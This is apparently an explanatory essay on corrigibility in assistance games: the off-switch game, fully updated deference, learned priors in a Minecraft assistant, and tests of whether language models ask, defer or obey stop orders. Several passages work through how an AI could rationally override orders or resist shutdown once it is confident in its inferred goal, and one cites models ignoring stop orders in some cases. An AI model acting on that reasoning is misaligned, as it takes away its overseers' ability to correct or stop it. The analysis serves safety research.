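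Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone take the pavement. People always take the pavement if the grass is forbidden. If it is allowed, a literal person takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that assumes the person is literal now thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the grass is forbidden, while a robot that assumes she is pedagogic is certain of it. If the grass is allowed and she was a literal person who happened to choose the pavement, the second robot has ruled out the truth and has no reason to ask.

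Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where the human and robot share a payoff, it is safer to assume people are literal. When a literal person is paired with a pedagogic robot, replacing the robot with a literal one can't lower the payoff, because a literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person. If the person then becomes pedagogic, the payoff still can't fall, because she changes her behaviour only in ways that help a literal robot. A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person, though a pedagogic robot with a pedagogic person does best of all.

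They checked this against data from 60 people who moved through a grid towards a goal, crossing coloured tiles that were either safe or took away points. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their demonstration, so they had a reason to teach. The robots had to work out which of the three colours were safe. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one, although the difference was not statistically significant.

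In simulations where people followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, so the real teachers must have departed from the model. The literal model fitted about 30% of them better. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, and they attribute the rest to unidentified differences between people and the model.

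They then gave the pedagogic robot a blend of the two models. The blend predicted people's actions far better, but the robot's guesses about their goals did not improve. A small example in the paper shows why the two can come apart. If only people with one goal ever take a certain action, seeing it reveals the goal, however often the model expected it. A model can therefore gain predictive accuracy on that action without becoming any better at inferring goals. In their example, one model makes nine observations four times as probable as its rival does, but gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the rival. (The printed calculation for the rival includes one factor of two-thirds too many, which would reverse the result.)

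### Fixing one unknown to learn another

Economists who study choices over time face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can't identify a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. Beliefs become easier to identify if researchers can treat the rewards as known, for example by assuming that a player who is serving wants to win. Similarly, if Rob knew that Alice wanted money, her call would show that she expected to beat Bob.

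Attempts to learn people's biases also have to take something as given. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations on similar tasks. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the method assumes that people are close to noisily rational and relies on supervised learning of the planner, which requires examples where the reward is already known. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's group found it difficult to learn biases without prior knowledge of them.

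In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues infer goals even from actions that fail. Their system models a person as planning a little, acting and then planning again, so it can attribute a failure to limited planning. It will misread failures that have other causes, such as a false belief.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. It assumes either that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero or that she gradually becomes noisily rational. In each case, it proves guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences or shows that such guarantees are impossible. A person with a lasting bias may meet neither assumption.

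Rob could also use evidence besides choices, as Skalse and Abate recommend. For example, he could ask Alice whether she was glad she stayed at the hotel. But her reply is also behaviour, and Christiano's table already contains her answers to every possible question. Rob still needs an assumption about how her words relate to what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Speech can still help if people are more reliable when they describe a preference than when they act on it, but the designer has to decide when that is true.

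An AI could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose. But the AI would have to know which variable represented her chance of winning, and finding the equivalent in a human brain is much harder.

A designer who can't choose between human models can have the AI keep several, which avoids false certainty but doesn't always preserve deference. Suppose Alice often books expensive hotels late at night. Rob thinks there is a 70% chance that she enjoys them, in which case tonight's booking is worth 30, and a 30% chance that she books on impulse and regrets it, in which case it is worth −40. Both models predict the same late-night bookings, so watching more of them doesn't change the odds. Booking at once has an expected value of 9. If Rob asks her tonight, she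 will say yes under either model, so asking is also worth 9. Δ is therefore zero, and Rob has no incentive to defer even though he is very unsure what she wants.

If Rob can wait until morning, and an impulsive Alice would then say no, asking is worth 0.7 × 30 = 21 and Δ rises to 12. But this calculation assumes that Alice's morning answer reflects what she really wants and that her answer at night may be a mistake. She would behave the same way if her answer at night reflected what she really wants and her morning answer might be the mistake.

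## Checking what happens as the agent learns

An AI that defers at first may stop once it has learned enough. Suppose a robot repeatedly faces the same choice between two actions, one worth 1 to the human and the other worth 0. She orders the right one 90% of the time, and her errors are independent. At the start, the robot thinks either action is equally likely to be right. Guessing is worth 0.5 on average and following her order is worth 0.9, so it defers. After one order it is 90% sure which action is right, and after a second matching order it is 98.8% sure. If her third order is for the other action, the robot will override it, because its judgement is now more reliable than hers.

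*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two AIs that can each act or ask for supervision. Dable-Heath and colleagues observed that the AIs lose corrigibility as they become certain which game they are playing, unless the human is perfectly rational, and they expect AIs that learn from the human to end up in this state. Designers could stop the AI from updating its beliefs, but then it would, for example, make coffee that is good enough for everybody instead of the best coffee for its owner. Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest limiting how far the AI's beliefs can move from its prior, but leave this for future work.

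### The limit of obedience

Milli and colleagues studied a robot that acts on its estimate of the human's goal even when her latest order conflicts with it. They proved that if the estimate converges on her true goal, the probability that the robot obeys an order converges to the probability that the order is optimal. Once the estimate is correct, the robot always takes the best action, which matches her order only when she has ordered the best action. As the robot learns, cases where the estimate is wrong become too rare to affect this limit.

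Suppose the office worker who prefers staples gives orders to a robot that makes two items per round. With β at 0.5, she orders two staples, her best option, 67% of the time. A robot that has learned her goal makes two staples every time, so it obeys 67% of her orders. She gets 1.5 per round from this robot, compared with 1.29 from one that always obeys. With β at 5, obedience falls to 37%, and the gain from disobedience rises from 0.21 to 0.47. A less reliable human therefore gains more from a disobedient robot once it has learned her goal, although learning takes longer because her orders are noisier.

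The theorem assumes that the robot's action in one round doesn't affect the next, and that its estimate of the human's goal converges on the truth. A Bayesian robot's estimate can do this only if its prior gives the true goal some probability. If the robot converges on a wrong goal, it will obey only the orders that are optimal for that goal. The human sees a robot that confidently overrules her whether it has converged on the right goal or a wrong one.

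An agent that has learned the right goal can still be shut down on request. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down whenever an attentive human would request it, under four conditions. The agent must know what the human values, be able to bring about its own shutdown, and know everything she observes, and she must never request shutdown when it isn't needed. The agent complies because it agrees with every request, so its compliance depends on having learned her values correctly.

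### Games with more than one round

In the 100-round game from *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a robot that shuts down gives up any other plan it could have tried. Suppose the human never errs and has just refused plan A. The robot thinks plan B is worth between −60 and 40 per round, with every value equally likely. If it stays on and proposes B, she has a 40% chance of approving, and B is then worth 20 on average in each of the 99 remaining rounds. Staying on is therefore worth 792 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. Even a 1% chance that B is worth 1 per round would keep the robot on.

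The repair described earlier, in which she answers "wait" instead of "off" if plan B is good, works only if she never confuses the two answers. If 5% of her answers are wrong, there is still a 3.4% chance that B is good after she says "off". The robot can stay on, ask about B in each of the next two rounds without acting, and carry out B for the remaining 97 rounds if she approves both times. This strategy is worth about 52, so the robot disobeys the order.

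*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* predicts that her mistakes will become more common as plans get longer and more complex, so it suggests asking her only about small, immediate actions. A commenter objects that small actions can also be hard to judge, since nobody could tell what an AI was doing by approving each bit it sends over the internet. The post also describes the way these robots fail as somewhat reassuring, because they usually pause or ask again and are unlikely to carry out the plan she has just refused. The robot in the example behaves this way, but that doesn't help someone who wants it off so that she can repair it.

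The problem arises because shutdown ends the game. Shutdown also ends the game in Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which forbids the agent from interfering with the switch instead of relying on uncertainty to discourage interference. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies a game where "off" lasts only one round, so the AI can still act in later rounds if it obeys. Repetition can then increase deference, because the human learns too.

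In Tong's example, a warehouse robot can see that a rack will collapse if it grabs an item at high speed, but its operator can't. The robot can only grab the item or ask her about it. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The grab is worth 430 to her if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't, or 49 on average, so she would let it proceed. Asking lowers the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the rack collapses. If she understood that the robot asks only when it sees a hazard, she would stop it. Over many rounds, she can learn to be suspicious by seeing accidents, or the robot can teach her what its questions mean by asking even when it expects her to ignore them.

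The robot's beliefs about her goals can still prevent this. Even if she understands its questions, asking is worthwhile only if the robot thinks there is more than about a 12% chance (100/840) that she would object to the hazard. Below that, it never asks, and it gets no more evidence about her goals because it sees her decision only when it asks. If it has underestimated how much she minds, it won't find out from her. Tong leaves the best policy over many rounds as an open problem.

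### Fully updated deference

The problem of fully updated deference extends this reasoning to an AI that can learn about people without their permission. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the problem in *updated deference*, and Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example. In the example, an AI assigns equal probability to three things people might want: blue paperclips (U₁), red paperclips (U₂) or yellow staples (U₃). People actually want none of these. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, its programmers rush for the off switch. The AI then rules out U₁ and considers U₂ and U₃ equally likely.

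Suppose the AI could achieve 100 by optimising the right function, and 0 by optimising a wrong one. It believes that people left to themselves would achieve 60 by the standard of whichever function is right, because their behaviour is related to it. It has five options:

| Option | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep optimising U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimise U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
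| Optimise U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Although the AI is better than people at optimising any of the three functions, shutting down is best because people already act on the right one. With more candidates left, people need even less skill for this to hold. If 100 functions were equally likely and had nothing in common, the AI's best guess would be worth 1, so people would only have to achieve more than 1. But the argument fails if some compromise does fairly well on all the remaining functions, because the AI would then choose it.

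Yudkowsky then adds a sixth option: avoid shutdown, study people until there is little left to learn, and optimise the function inferred from them. If the AI expects to identify the right function 95% of the time, this option is worth 95. That is better than shutting down, so the AI's uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to allow shutdown. *The Veto Variable* makes the general point that once an agent treats its goal as settled and expects nothing useful from human intervention, an override can only hinder it.

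The AI can resist before it finishes learning. It can't yet tell whether it will settle on red paperclips or yellow staples, but it can foresee that it will want to be running either way. The sixth option is better than shutdown whichever function turns out to be right, so the AI prefers it even while uncertain. Yudkowsky also argues from Bayes' rule, under which an agent can't predict which way its own beliefs will shift. If even people can predict that the AI will end up wanting to run things without them, a sufficiently capable AI can predict it too, and should act on that conclusion now.

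A reader of the article replied that after a shutdown, people would probably have help from later AI systems, perhaps including a repaired version of the same one. If this raised the value of shutting down from 60 to 97, the AI would again accept shutdown. But it would have to trust its successor to do better by the standard of the right function.

The sixth option is a version of a case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already raised, in which the robot has another source of information. In the hotel example, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice and that she answers wrongly 10% of the time. Deferring to her is worth 15.4 and booking at once is worth 10, so Δ is 5.4. If Rob could instead consult her past reviews, and they pointed to the wrong choice only 2% of the time, deciding from them would be worth about 17.5. Δ would then fall to −2.1, and Rob would no longer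 have an incentive to defer. If Alice never made mistakes, deferring would be worth 18, and no other source could do better.

In a reply that Alexander published along with Yudkowsky's answers, Russell says that "keep observing" is just another action in the off-switch game. If the AI isn't sure people will allow this, it should propose to keep observing and let them object. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell doesn't see a problem.

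He is right that Theorem 1 covers this action if the AI believes that people never err. The AI would then infer from a shutdown order that continuing to observe, and everything it would do afterwards, was worse than being off. But the AI in Yudkowsky's example thinks that people pursue a goal of their own that is only correlated with the right function, so it can see the order as a mistake that would achieve 60 when 95 was available. Fully updated deference requires that the AI both has a chance to learn and thinks people might be wrong to stop it.

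### Attempts to preserve the uncertainty

One possible repair is to make the AI believe that it can't learn more by watching people, so that it has no reason to wait. Yudkowsky argues that this would also remove its reason to defer. The AI accepts shutdown because it believes that people's actions depend on which function is right, and if they do, the AI will learn the function by watching them.

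Suppose instead that people would do much the same thing whichever of the remaining functions was right, and that the result would score fairly well on all of them. A more capable AI could probably find something that scores even higher on every one. If no possible evidence bears on which function is right, the AI maximises their average, just as if it had a fixed goal.

A more ambitious repair would make the AI share its designers' worry that its final conclusion will be wrong however carefully it reasons. It would treat people's attempts to shut it down as evidence of such an error. An ordinary Bayesian agent would also update on that evidence, but it would then trust its new conclusion. Yudkowsky compares the belief the AI would need to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, who predicts people's choices almost perfectly, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he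 chooses. The man can't escape by taking the prediction into account, because Death has already allowed for that. Some non-standard decision theories can represent this situation, and Yudkowsky suggests them for further research.

### Whether it is a separate problem

Russell objects mainly to the prior in the paperclip example. He points out that an AI can become certain of such a bad goal only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero. He therefore thinks the example mostly repeats the familiar point that an AI with a fixed goal won't want people to switch it off.

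If the prior does include the true goal, the AI's resistance to shutdown can benefit people. Suppose they want yellow staples. An AI that stays on and learns this is worth 95 to them, and shutting it down is worth 60, so they would be wrong to stop it. The resistance does harm only if the AI is mistaken about how shutdown would affect them. A faulty prior or human model could cause that mistake. So could competition between developers, if keeping beliefs accurate takes a lot of resources and developers prefer systems that act effectively to systems that keep track of what they don't know. On this view, fully updated deference is a consequence of these failures rather than a separate problem.

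An AI with the right prior and human model might also keep learning for a very long time. If it expects to be useful for a billion years, spending a thousand of them on one question reduces the total value by only a millionth. This is worthwhile if there is more than about one chance in a million that the answer will double the value of everything that follows. Waiting this long requires a suitable discount factor as well as a good prior. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, a delay of a thousand years would lose more than 99.99% of the value, so the AI would settle for its best guess much sooner. Yudkowsky similarly argues in his exchange with Russell that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence valuable enough to justify the search, which can happen long before it is certain.

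Yudkowsky thinks this defence misses the reason for wanting corrigibility, which is that the AI's final conclusion may be wrong. He expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values. Christiano's easy goal inference problem supports this worry. Carey likewise wants AIs to obey shutdown commands even if their prior is partly wrong, on a weaker assumption such as that one small, verified module has been implemented correctly.

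The AI's own calculation is the same whether or not its prior is right. In this table, the last two columns measure outcomes by what people really want:

| The AI's prior | What the AI expects if it stays on | What people get if it stays on | What people get if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the true goal | 95 | 95 | 60 |
| Includes only a close substitute | 95 | 94.9 | 60 |
| Includes nothing close | 95 | 0 | 60 |

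Russell relies on the middle row when he argues that a slightly wrong prior would do little harm. If optimising the substitute gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they are still much better off than they would be without the AI. Alexander notes that the AI would resist shutdown even if its goal were only 0.1% different from people's. They can both be right, because Russell is talking about how good the outcome is, while Alexander is talking about whether people can change it.

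Russell also defines the difference by its effect on the outcome, which assumes that the error is harmless once a powerful AI optimises for it. Skalse and Abate's results give some reason to doubt this, since in the worst case a tiny error in the human model can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. In the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a co-author gives the example of an AI that is convinced its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the AI concludes that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes.

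The table shows how confident designers would have to be in the prior to prefer an AI that resists shutdown. Suppose the prior either includes the true goal or includes nothing close, and people have a 10% chance of misjudging which. If they can shut the AI down, they get 91.5 on average when the prior is right and 54 when it is wrong. If the AI resists, they get 95 when the prior is right and 0 when it is wrong. Resistance is better only if the probability that the prior is right is above about 94%. If acting on a wrong prior loses 1,000 instead of yielding 0, the threshold rises to 99.6%.

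Letting a fully updated AI overrule people therefore makes sense only if we are very sure of its prior and human model, or believe that any errors in them will stay small when the AI acts on them. Even a modest doubt about either is reason enough to keep the off switch working, provided that people can usually tell when the AI has gone wrong. The AI can't weigh this doubt itself, because all its hypotheses assume that its prior includes the true goal.

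## Where the prior comes from in systems that have been built

How much we can trust an AI's prior depends on how its designers obtained it. In the examples so far, someone chose a handful of numbers as the prior. Nobody can write down a probability for every goal a real user might have, so the people who build working assistants collect examples of goals and train on those.

### A prior made of houses

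Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant to help a person build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). The goal θ is a complete plan of the finished house, which only the person can see. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

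The plans came from CraftAssist, a collection of houses that study participants built in Minecraft after being asked to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down houses that were too big for the grid, set some aside for testing, and drew one of the others at random for each practice game. A neural network learned the prior by predicting which type of block belonged at each position, based on everything both players had done so far. The prior was never written as a formula.

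The network gives every block type at least a little probability at every position, so it never completely rules out a plan. But its hypotheses only cover which blocks go where, so they can't represent a player's wish to build the roof herself. If she tried to keep the assistant away from the roof, it would treat her attempts as information about where the blocks should go.

The network that learned the prior also tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalised it for departing from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, although the margins of error overlap.

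"AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games" first tests PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. An untrained assistant places most blocks incorrectly, so the PPO assistant learned to place almost none. It did slightly better when rewarded only for its own blocks, but the paper warns that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself. The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the person's goal and next action, then searches through possible continuations to choose a move.

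### Eight models of the builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for their assistant. Two assume that people build almost optimally, and one of these approximates a noisily rational human. Three imitate recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. The other three, called piKL models, combine imitation with a search for rewarding moves. This table shows the two near-optimal models and the best model of each other kind:

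| Human model | Average probability it gave to a real person's next action | Share of the house it built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 1 in 200,000 | 99% |
| Near-optimal, with search | 1 in 900 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1 in 7 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1 in 7 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The probabilities are geometric averages calculated from the reported prediction errors, assuming those errors use natural logarithms. The noisily rational model, which many of the results on deference assume, was the worst predictor. It did worse than random guessing among the game's roughly 20,000 actions, so it must have had far too little noise. Assistants trained with either near-optimal model also helped least when paired with the other human models, and those trained with piKL models helped most.

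In the standard assistance game, the human's action can depend only on the current state and her goal. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model that also used her earlier actions predicted people's actions better, perhaps because it could adjust to how skilled a player was.

They then paired several assistants with the best piKL model. Without help, this simulated person took 245 actions to complete 90% of the house. With AssistanceZero, it took 179 actions to complete 93%. An assistant that imitated an expert human helper saved only about four actions.

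Sixteen real people then each built one house several times, with different helpers. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

The real players, and the pairings with other human models, tested the assistant outside its assumptions about behaviour but not outside its assumptions about goals. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection, and no player was asked to build anything else, such as a bridge. Each player saw her plan as a transparent overlay in the game, so she knew θ exactly, and it never changed. The game also has no off switch, so the good results are evidence that a learned prior can make an assistant useful, but little evidence about whether it would defer when the prior is wrong.

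### What two newer algorithms take for granted

Lazarski and Fisac showed how a person can correct a robot that expects informative moves, whatever the robot's prior, but their result requires a finite list of goals that includes the person's own. She also has to know the robot's prior, because she works out how a simpler robot would respond to each of her moves. Each goal must also have a move that is best for that goal and no other, and she must be able to make that move without losing anything. There can't be more goals than moves, so no single action in the Minecraft game could identify one of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

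The robot must also assume that people are extremely precise. In the block-building example, a correct block is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. If the robot gives the shape the human wants a prior probability of 1%, and she expects a robot with a β of 1, then someone who wanted the other shape would gain only 0.017 by putting her block on top instead of at the side. A side block therefore changes the robot's mind only if the robot thinks such a person would almost never pass up that gain, which means assuming a human β below about 0.004. If the robot assumed a human β of 0.1, it would still be 98% sure that she wanted the other shape. Lazarski and Fisac checked their method by calculating the robot's beliefs in this example and did not test it on people.

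*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* uses no prior. The assistant needs to know only which actions it can take. For each human action, it learns separately which of its responses earn the most reward. It can do this because it sees the reward after every round, which CIRL does not allow. Someone therefore has to score every outcome correctly. The human also has to follow a matching algorithm. If one of her actions is an order to stop, the assistant has to learn what the order means by trying different responses, including ignoring it.

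Over many rounds, the pair is guaranteed about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The guarantee is weak protection against disasters because it applies to rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the best outcome has a reward of 10, being off has a reward of 0 and the worst outcome has a reward of −1,000. After rescaling, being off scores 0.99, so an assistant could satisfy the guarantee while doing far worse than if it had stayed off.

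### Language models as assistance-game agents

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots the way they trained their Minecraft assistant. Messages would be the actions, a collection of written task descriptions would supply the goals, and a language model simulating the user would be the human model.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, built something close to this. They had a language model summarise what the user wanted in each of many real conversations. During training, the simulated user and the models that scored the conversation received this summary, but the assistant didn't. The assistant's prior therefore reflects a language model's summaries of what people asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for between April 2023 and May 2024.

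The choice of human model again made a difference. When the simulated user was a language model told to play the user, 283 real people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. When it was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, the figure was 58%. Suh and colleagues attribute the weaker result to role-playing models, which tend to be more cooperative and predictable than real users. They measured which assistant people preferred, not whether the trained assistant asked or deferred more.

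An assistance-game agent keeps probabilities for what the user wants and acts on them, but even an assistant trained this way may not. Training a neural network is a search for any program that scores well on the training examples, and many programs can do that. Suppose every ambiguous hotel request in the training data lacks a date. One program might estimate what the user wants and ask her when Δ is large enough. Another might ask whenever the date is missing. Both get the same score in training, but given a request that has a date and could refer to either of two cities, the first program asks and the second books a room.

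Such programs are hard to tell apart by their results. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned off AssistanceZero's search at test time and let the network choose moves directly, the assistant still built 27% of the house. The network had learned to predict goals during training, so it may still have used those predictions internally, but we can't tell from its score whether it did.

### Whether uncertain models ask

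Even if nobody can infer a language model's beliefs about its user from its training, researchers can measure whether it asks more questions when it seems less sure. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the AI has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. They separately asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 how likely each piece was to be the right one. All three models were more likely to hold back from placing a piece when their stated beliefs were more spread out, but the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.39). The models asked for clarification on only 3.5% (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5) of instructions.

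The models' uncertainty also failed to reflect a common cause of error. Vague descriptions made the models less accurate and more uncertain. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed their uncertainty, because they often chose a look-alike and were almost as confident in it as they had been in the right piece. An AI that calculated Δ from beliefs like these would underestimate the benefit of asking.

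Poelitz and colleagues also had 210 people read recorded exchanges and say whether they would accept the AI's choice of piece. Most of them could not see the board. The last column of this table gives the resulting Δ for an AI whose choices are equally likely to be right, which is worth 1, or wrong, which is worth −1:

| The AI's message | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
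| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.004 |
| With a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 0.11 |
| With a description, and a warning when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 0.05 |
| With a description, and a warning on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% | 0.19 |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong choices as readily as right ones, so waiting for their approval would not help the AI. Describing the piece made their approval informative. Adding warnings based on the model's own uncertainty undid about half of that benefit. The condition in the last row required experimenters who already knew the right answers.

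In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three other models to request clarification when uncertain, but the models often failed to do so appropriately, even in simple tasks.

In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), eight language models predicted recorded human decisions, such as which of two films a user had rated more highly. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or hand the decision to a person. If a wrong action is R times as bad as handing over, a model should act only when its probability of being right is above 1 − 1/R, which is 75% when R is 4. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the models information about how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each case, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91%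 for GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, so they would usually hand over even when the prediction was certain to be right. A model's apparent estimate of its own accuracy did not predict its threshold.

Fine-tuning one model on worked calculations of expected cost corrected its decision rule, and it then made almost perfect decisions, even about films, which were not in the fine-tuning data. But the calculation needs a probability, and when the researchers stopped supplying one, the model generated its own and was right only about 84% of the time.

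*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, November 2026) let seven models either answer a quiz question themselves or consult an expert, and varied the expert's stated accuracy and the penalty for asking. The models were uncertain about the answers rather than anyone's goals, but the choice has the same form as the choice to defer. All seven asked more often when they were less confident, but otherwise they hardly responded to how asking would affect their expected score. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have made them ask 42 to 72 percentage points more often, but the actual change was between −4 and +6 points. When the penalty was so large that even a correct expert answer scored less than a wrong answer of their own, they still asked between 21% and 94% of the time.

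These models' decisions to ask were not based on a calculation that asking was worthwhile, though a model that asks too often may look safe. Small changes in wording also affected how often they asked. When told that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, five of the seven asked more, one of them by 23 percentage points.

The puzzle and the quiz have right answers, but a user may not yet know what she wants. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested shopping assistants with simulated users whose preferences grow as they learn what products can do. No model discovered more than 54% of these preferences. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask users to confirm what they had already said clearly, which can't help them form new preferences.

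### Why shutdown tests do not test the theorem

Language models usually stop when told to, but not always. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop orders into recorded computer tasks and found that seven models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of task.

The off-switch theorem is about whether an agent asks before acting, given its beliefs about the action and the person's reliability, and a shutdown test measures neither belief. The order to stop may also give no evidence about whether the task is harmful, for example when the reason given is that the agent has nearly used up its computing budget. A model trained to obey every stop order would pass the test even if it were certain of what the user wanted. The test might also fail a model that reasoned exactly as the theorem describes, if the model resisted shutdown because it thought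 the person was mistaken.

To test the theorem, researchers would have to vary how harmful a model thinks its action might be and how reliable it thinks the person is, then check whether it defers when Δ is positive. The quiz experiment did something similar for factual answers, and the models asked the expert almost as often when it was right 60% of the time as when it was right 95%.

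## Designs that make deference depend less on the prior

A designer who can't be sure that an AI's prior is right can still try to limit the harm from a wrong one. Some designs keep the assistance game but change how the AI forms its estimates or when it starts to act on them. Others give the AI a reason to accept shutdown that doesn't depend on its beliefs about human goals.

### Adding uncertainty on purpose

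A robot defers because it is uncertain about what the human wants, so the simplest design gives it more uncertainty than its evidence supports. The confident Rob, for example, thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, and it books without asking because it believes she errs 2% of the time. If the designer widens the range to between −40 and 120, the average stays at 40, but Rob now asks as long as it believes she errs less than 10% of the time.

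If the original range was right, the extra uncertainty loses 0.32 on average. If the hotel is really worth −30, the extra uncertainty cuts the average loss from 30 to 0.6. Adding it is better on average if the chance of a mistake that bad is more than about 1%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who programs a robot for customers who differ in how much they value an action. Each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of that value, and the designer can make the robot less certain by telling it that the estimates are noisier than they are. The robot's incentive to defer grew with its uncertainty. But it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and less as the designer added more uncertainty.

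The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Asking lets Alice reject a bad hotel, but it doesn't help Rob choose which hotel to propose. Suppose one of ten hotels is worth 50 to her, the other nine are worth 5 each, and a review site picks out the best one 90% of the time. Rob's proposal is worth 45.5 on average if it trusts the site, but only 9.5 if it ignores the site and has to pick at random. Alice still approves the random pick because it is better than nothing.

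The extra uncertainty also has to be about whether the action does harm. More doubt about paperclips and staples would still give the office robot no reason to ask. The designer has to give more weight to outcomes in which the action is harmful, which requires some idea of what the harm could be.

### Estimates that ignore the prior

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that uses no prior. It uses only the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that best explains the human's orders. If the human is noisily rational, a wrong value of β doesn't change what this robot does.

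A human with weights θ orders an action with features φ with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ/β), so her orders depend on the weights and the noise β only through the ratio θ/β. The robot finds the ratio that best fits her orders and multiplies it by its assumed β to get the weights. If the assumed β is ten times too large, every weight and every action's estimated reward will also be ten times too large, so the best action stays the same.

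A Bayesian robot lacks this protection because its prior is over θ itself rather than the ratio. If it assumes a very small β, it treats each order as nearly conclusive evidence that outweighs the prior, but if it assumes a very large β, it learns almost nothing from orders and acts on its prior. Its action can therefore change with the assumed β even if the human's orders stay the same.

In the office example, after the person made two staples, the Bayesian robot that started with even odds made 90 staples if it assumed a β of 0.5, and 50 of each item if it assumed 5. A maximum-likelihood robot makes 90 staples in both cases. If β is really 0.5, this is worth 62 on average, compared with 50 for a Bayesian robot that wrongly assumed 5. If β is really 5, 90 staples are worth only 47 on average, and a Bayesian robot that correctly assumes 5 does better by making 50 of each item. Because the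 maximum-likelihood robot's choice doesn't depend on the assumed β, a wrong assumption about how noisy the person is can't affect it, but it also can't allow for the noise.

This robustness doesn't extend to other kinds of human error, and Milli and colleagues note that people aren't truly noisily rational. The designer also has to cap the size of the weights. Otherwise there is no best estimate after a single order, because scaling up any weights that explain the order always makes it a little more probable.

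A more serious drawback is that the robot does not track its uncertainty, which the result of Benavoli and colleagues implies will keep it from ever deferring to a fallible human. Maximum likelihood helps a robot interpret orders that people give unprompted, but it removes the robot's reason to ask for them.

### A trial period of obedience

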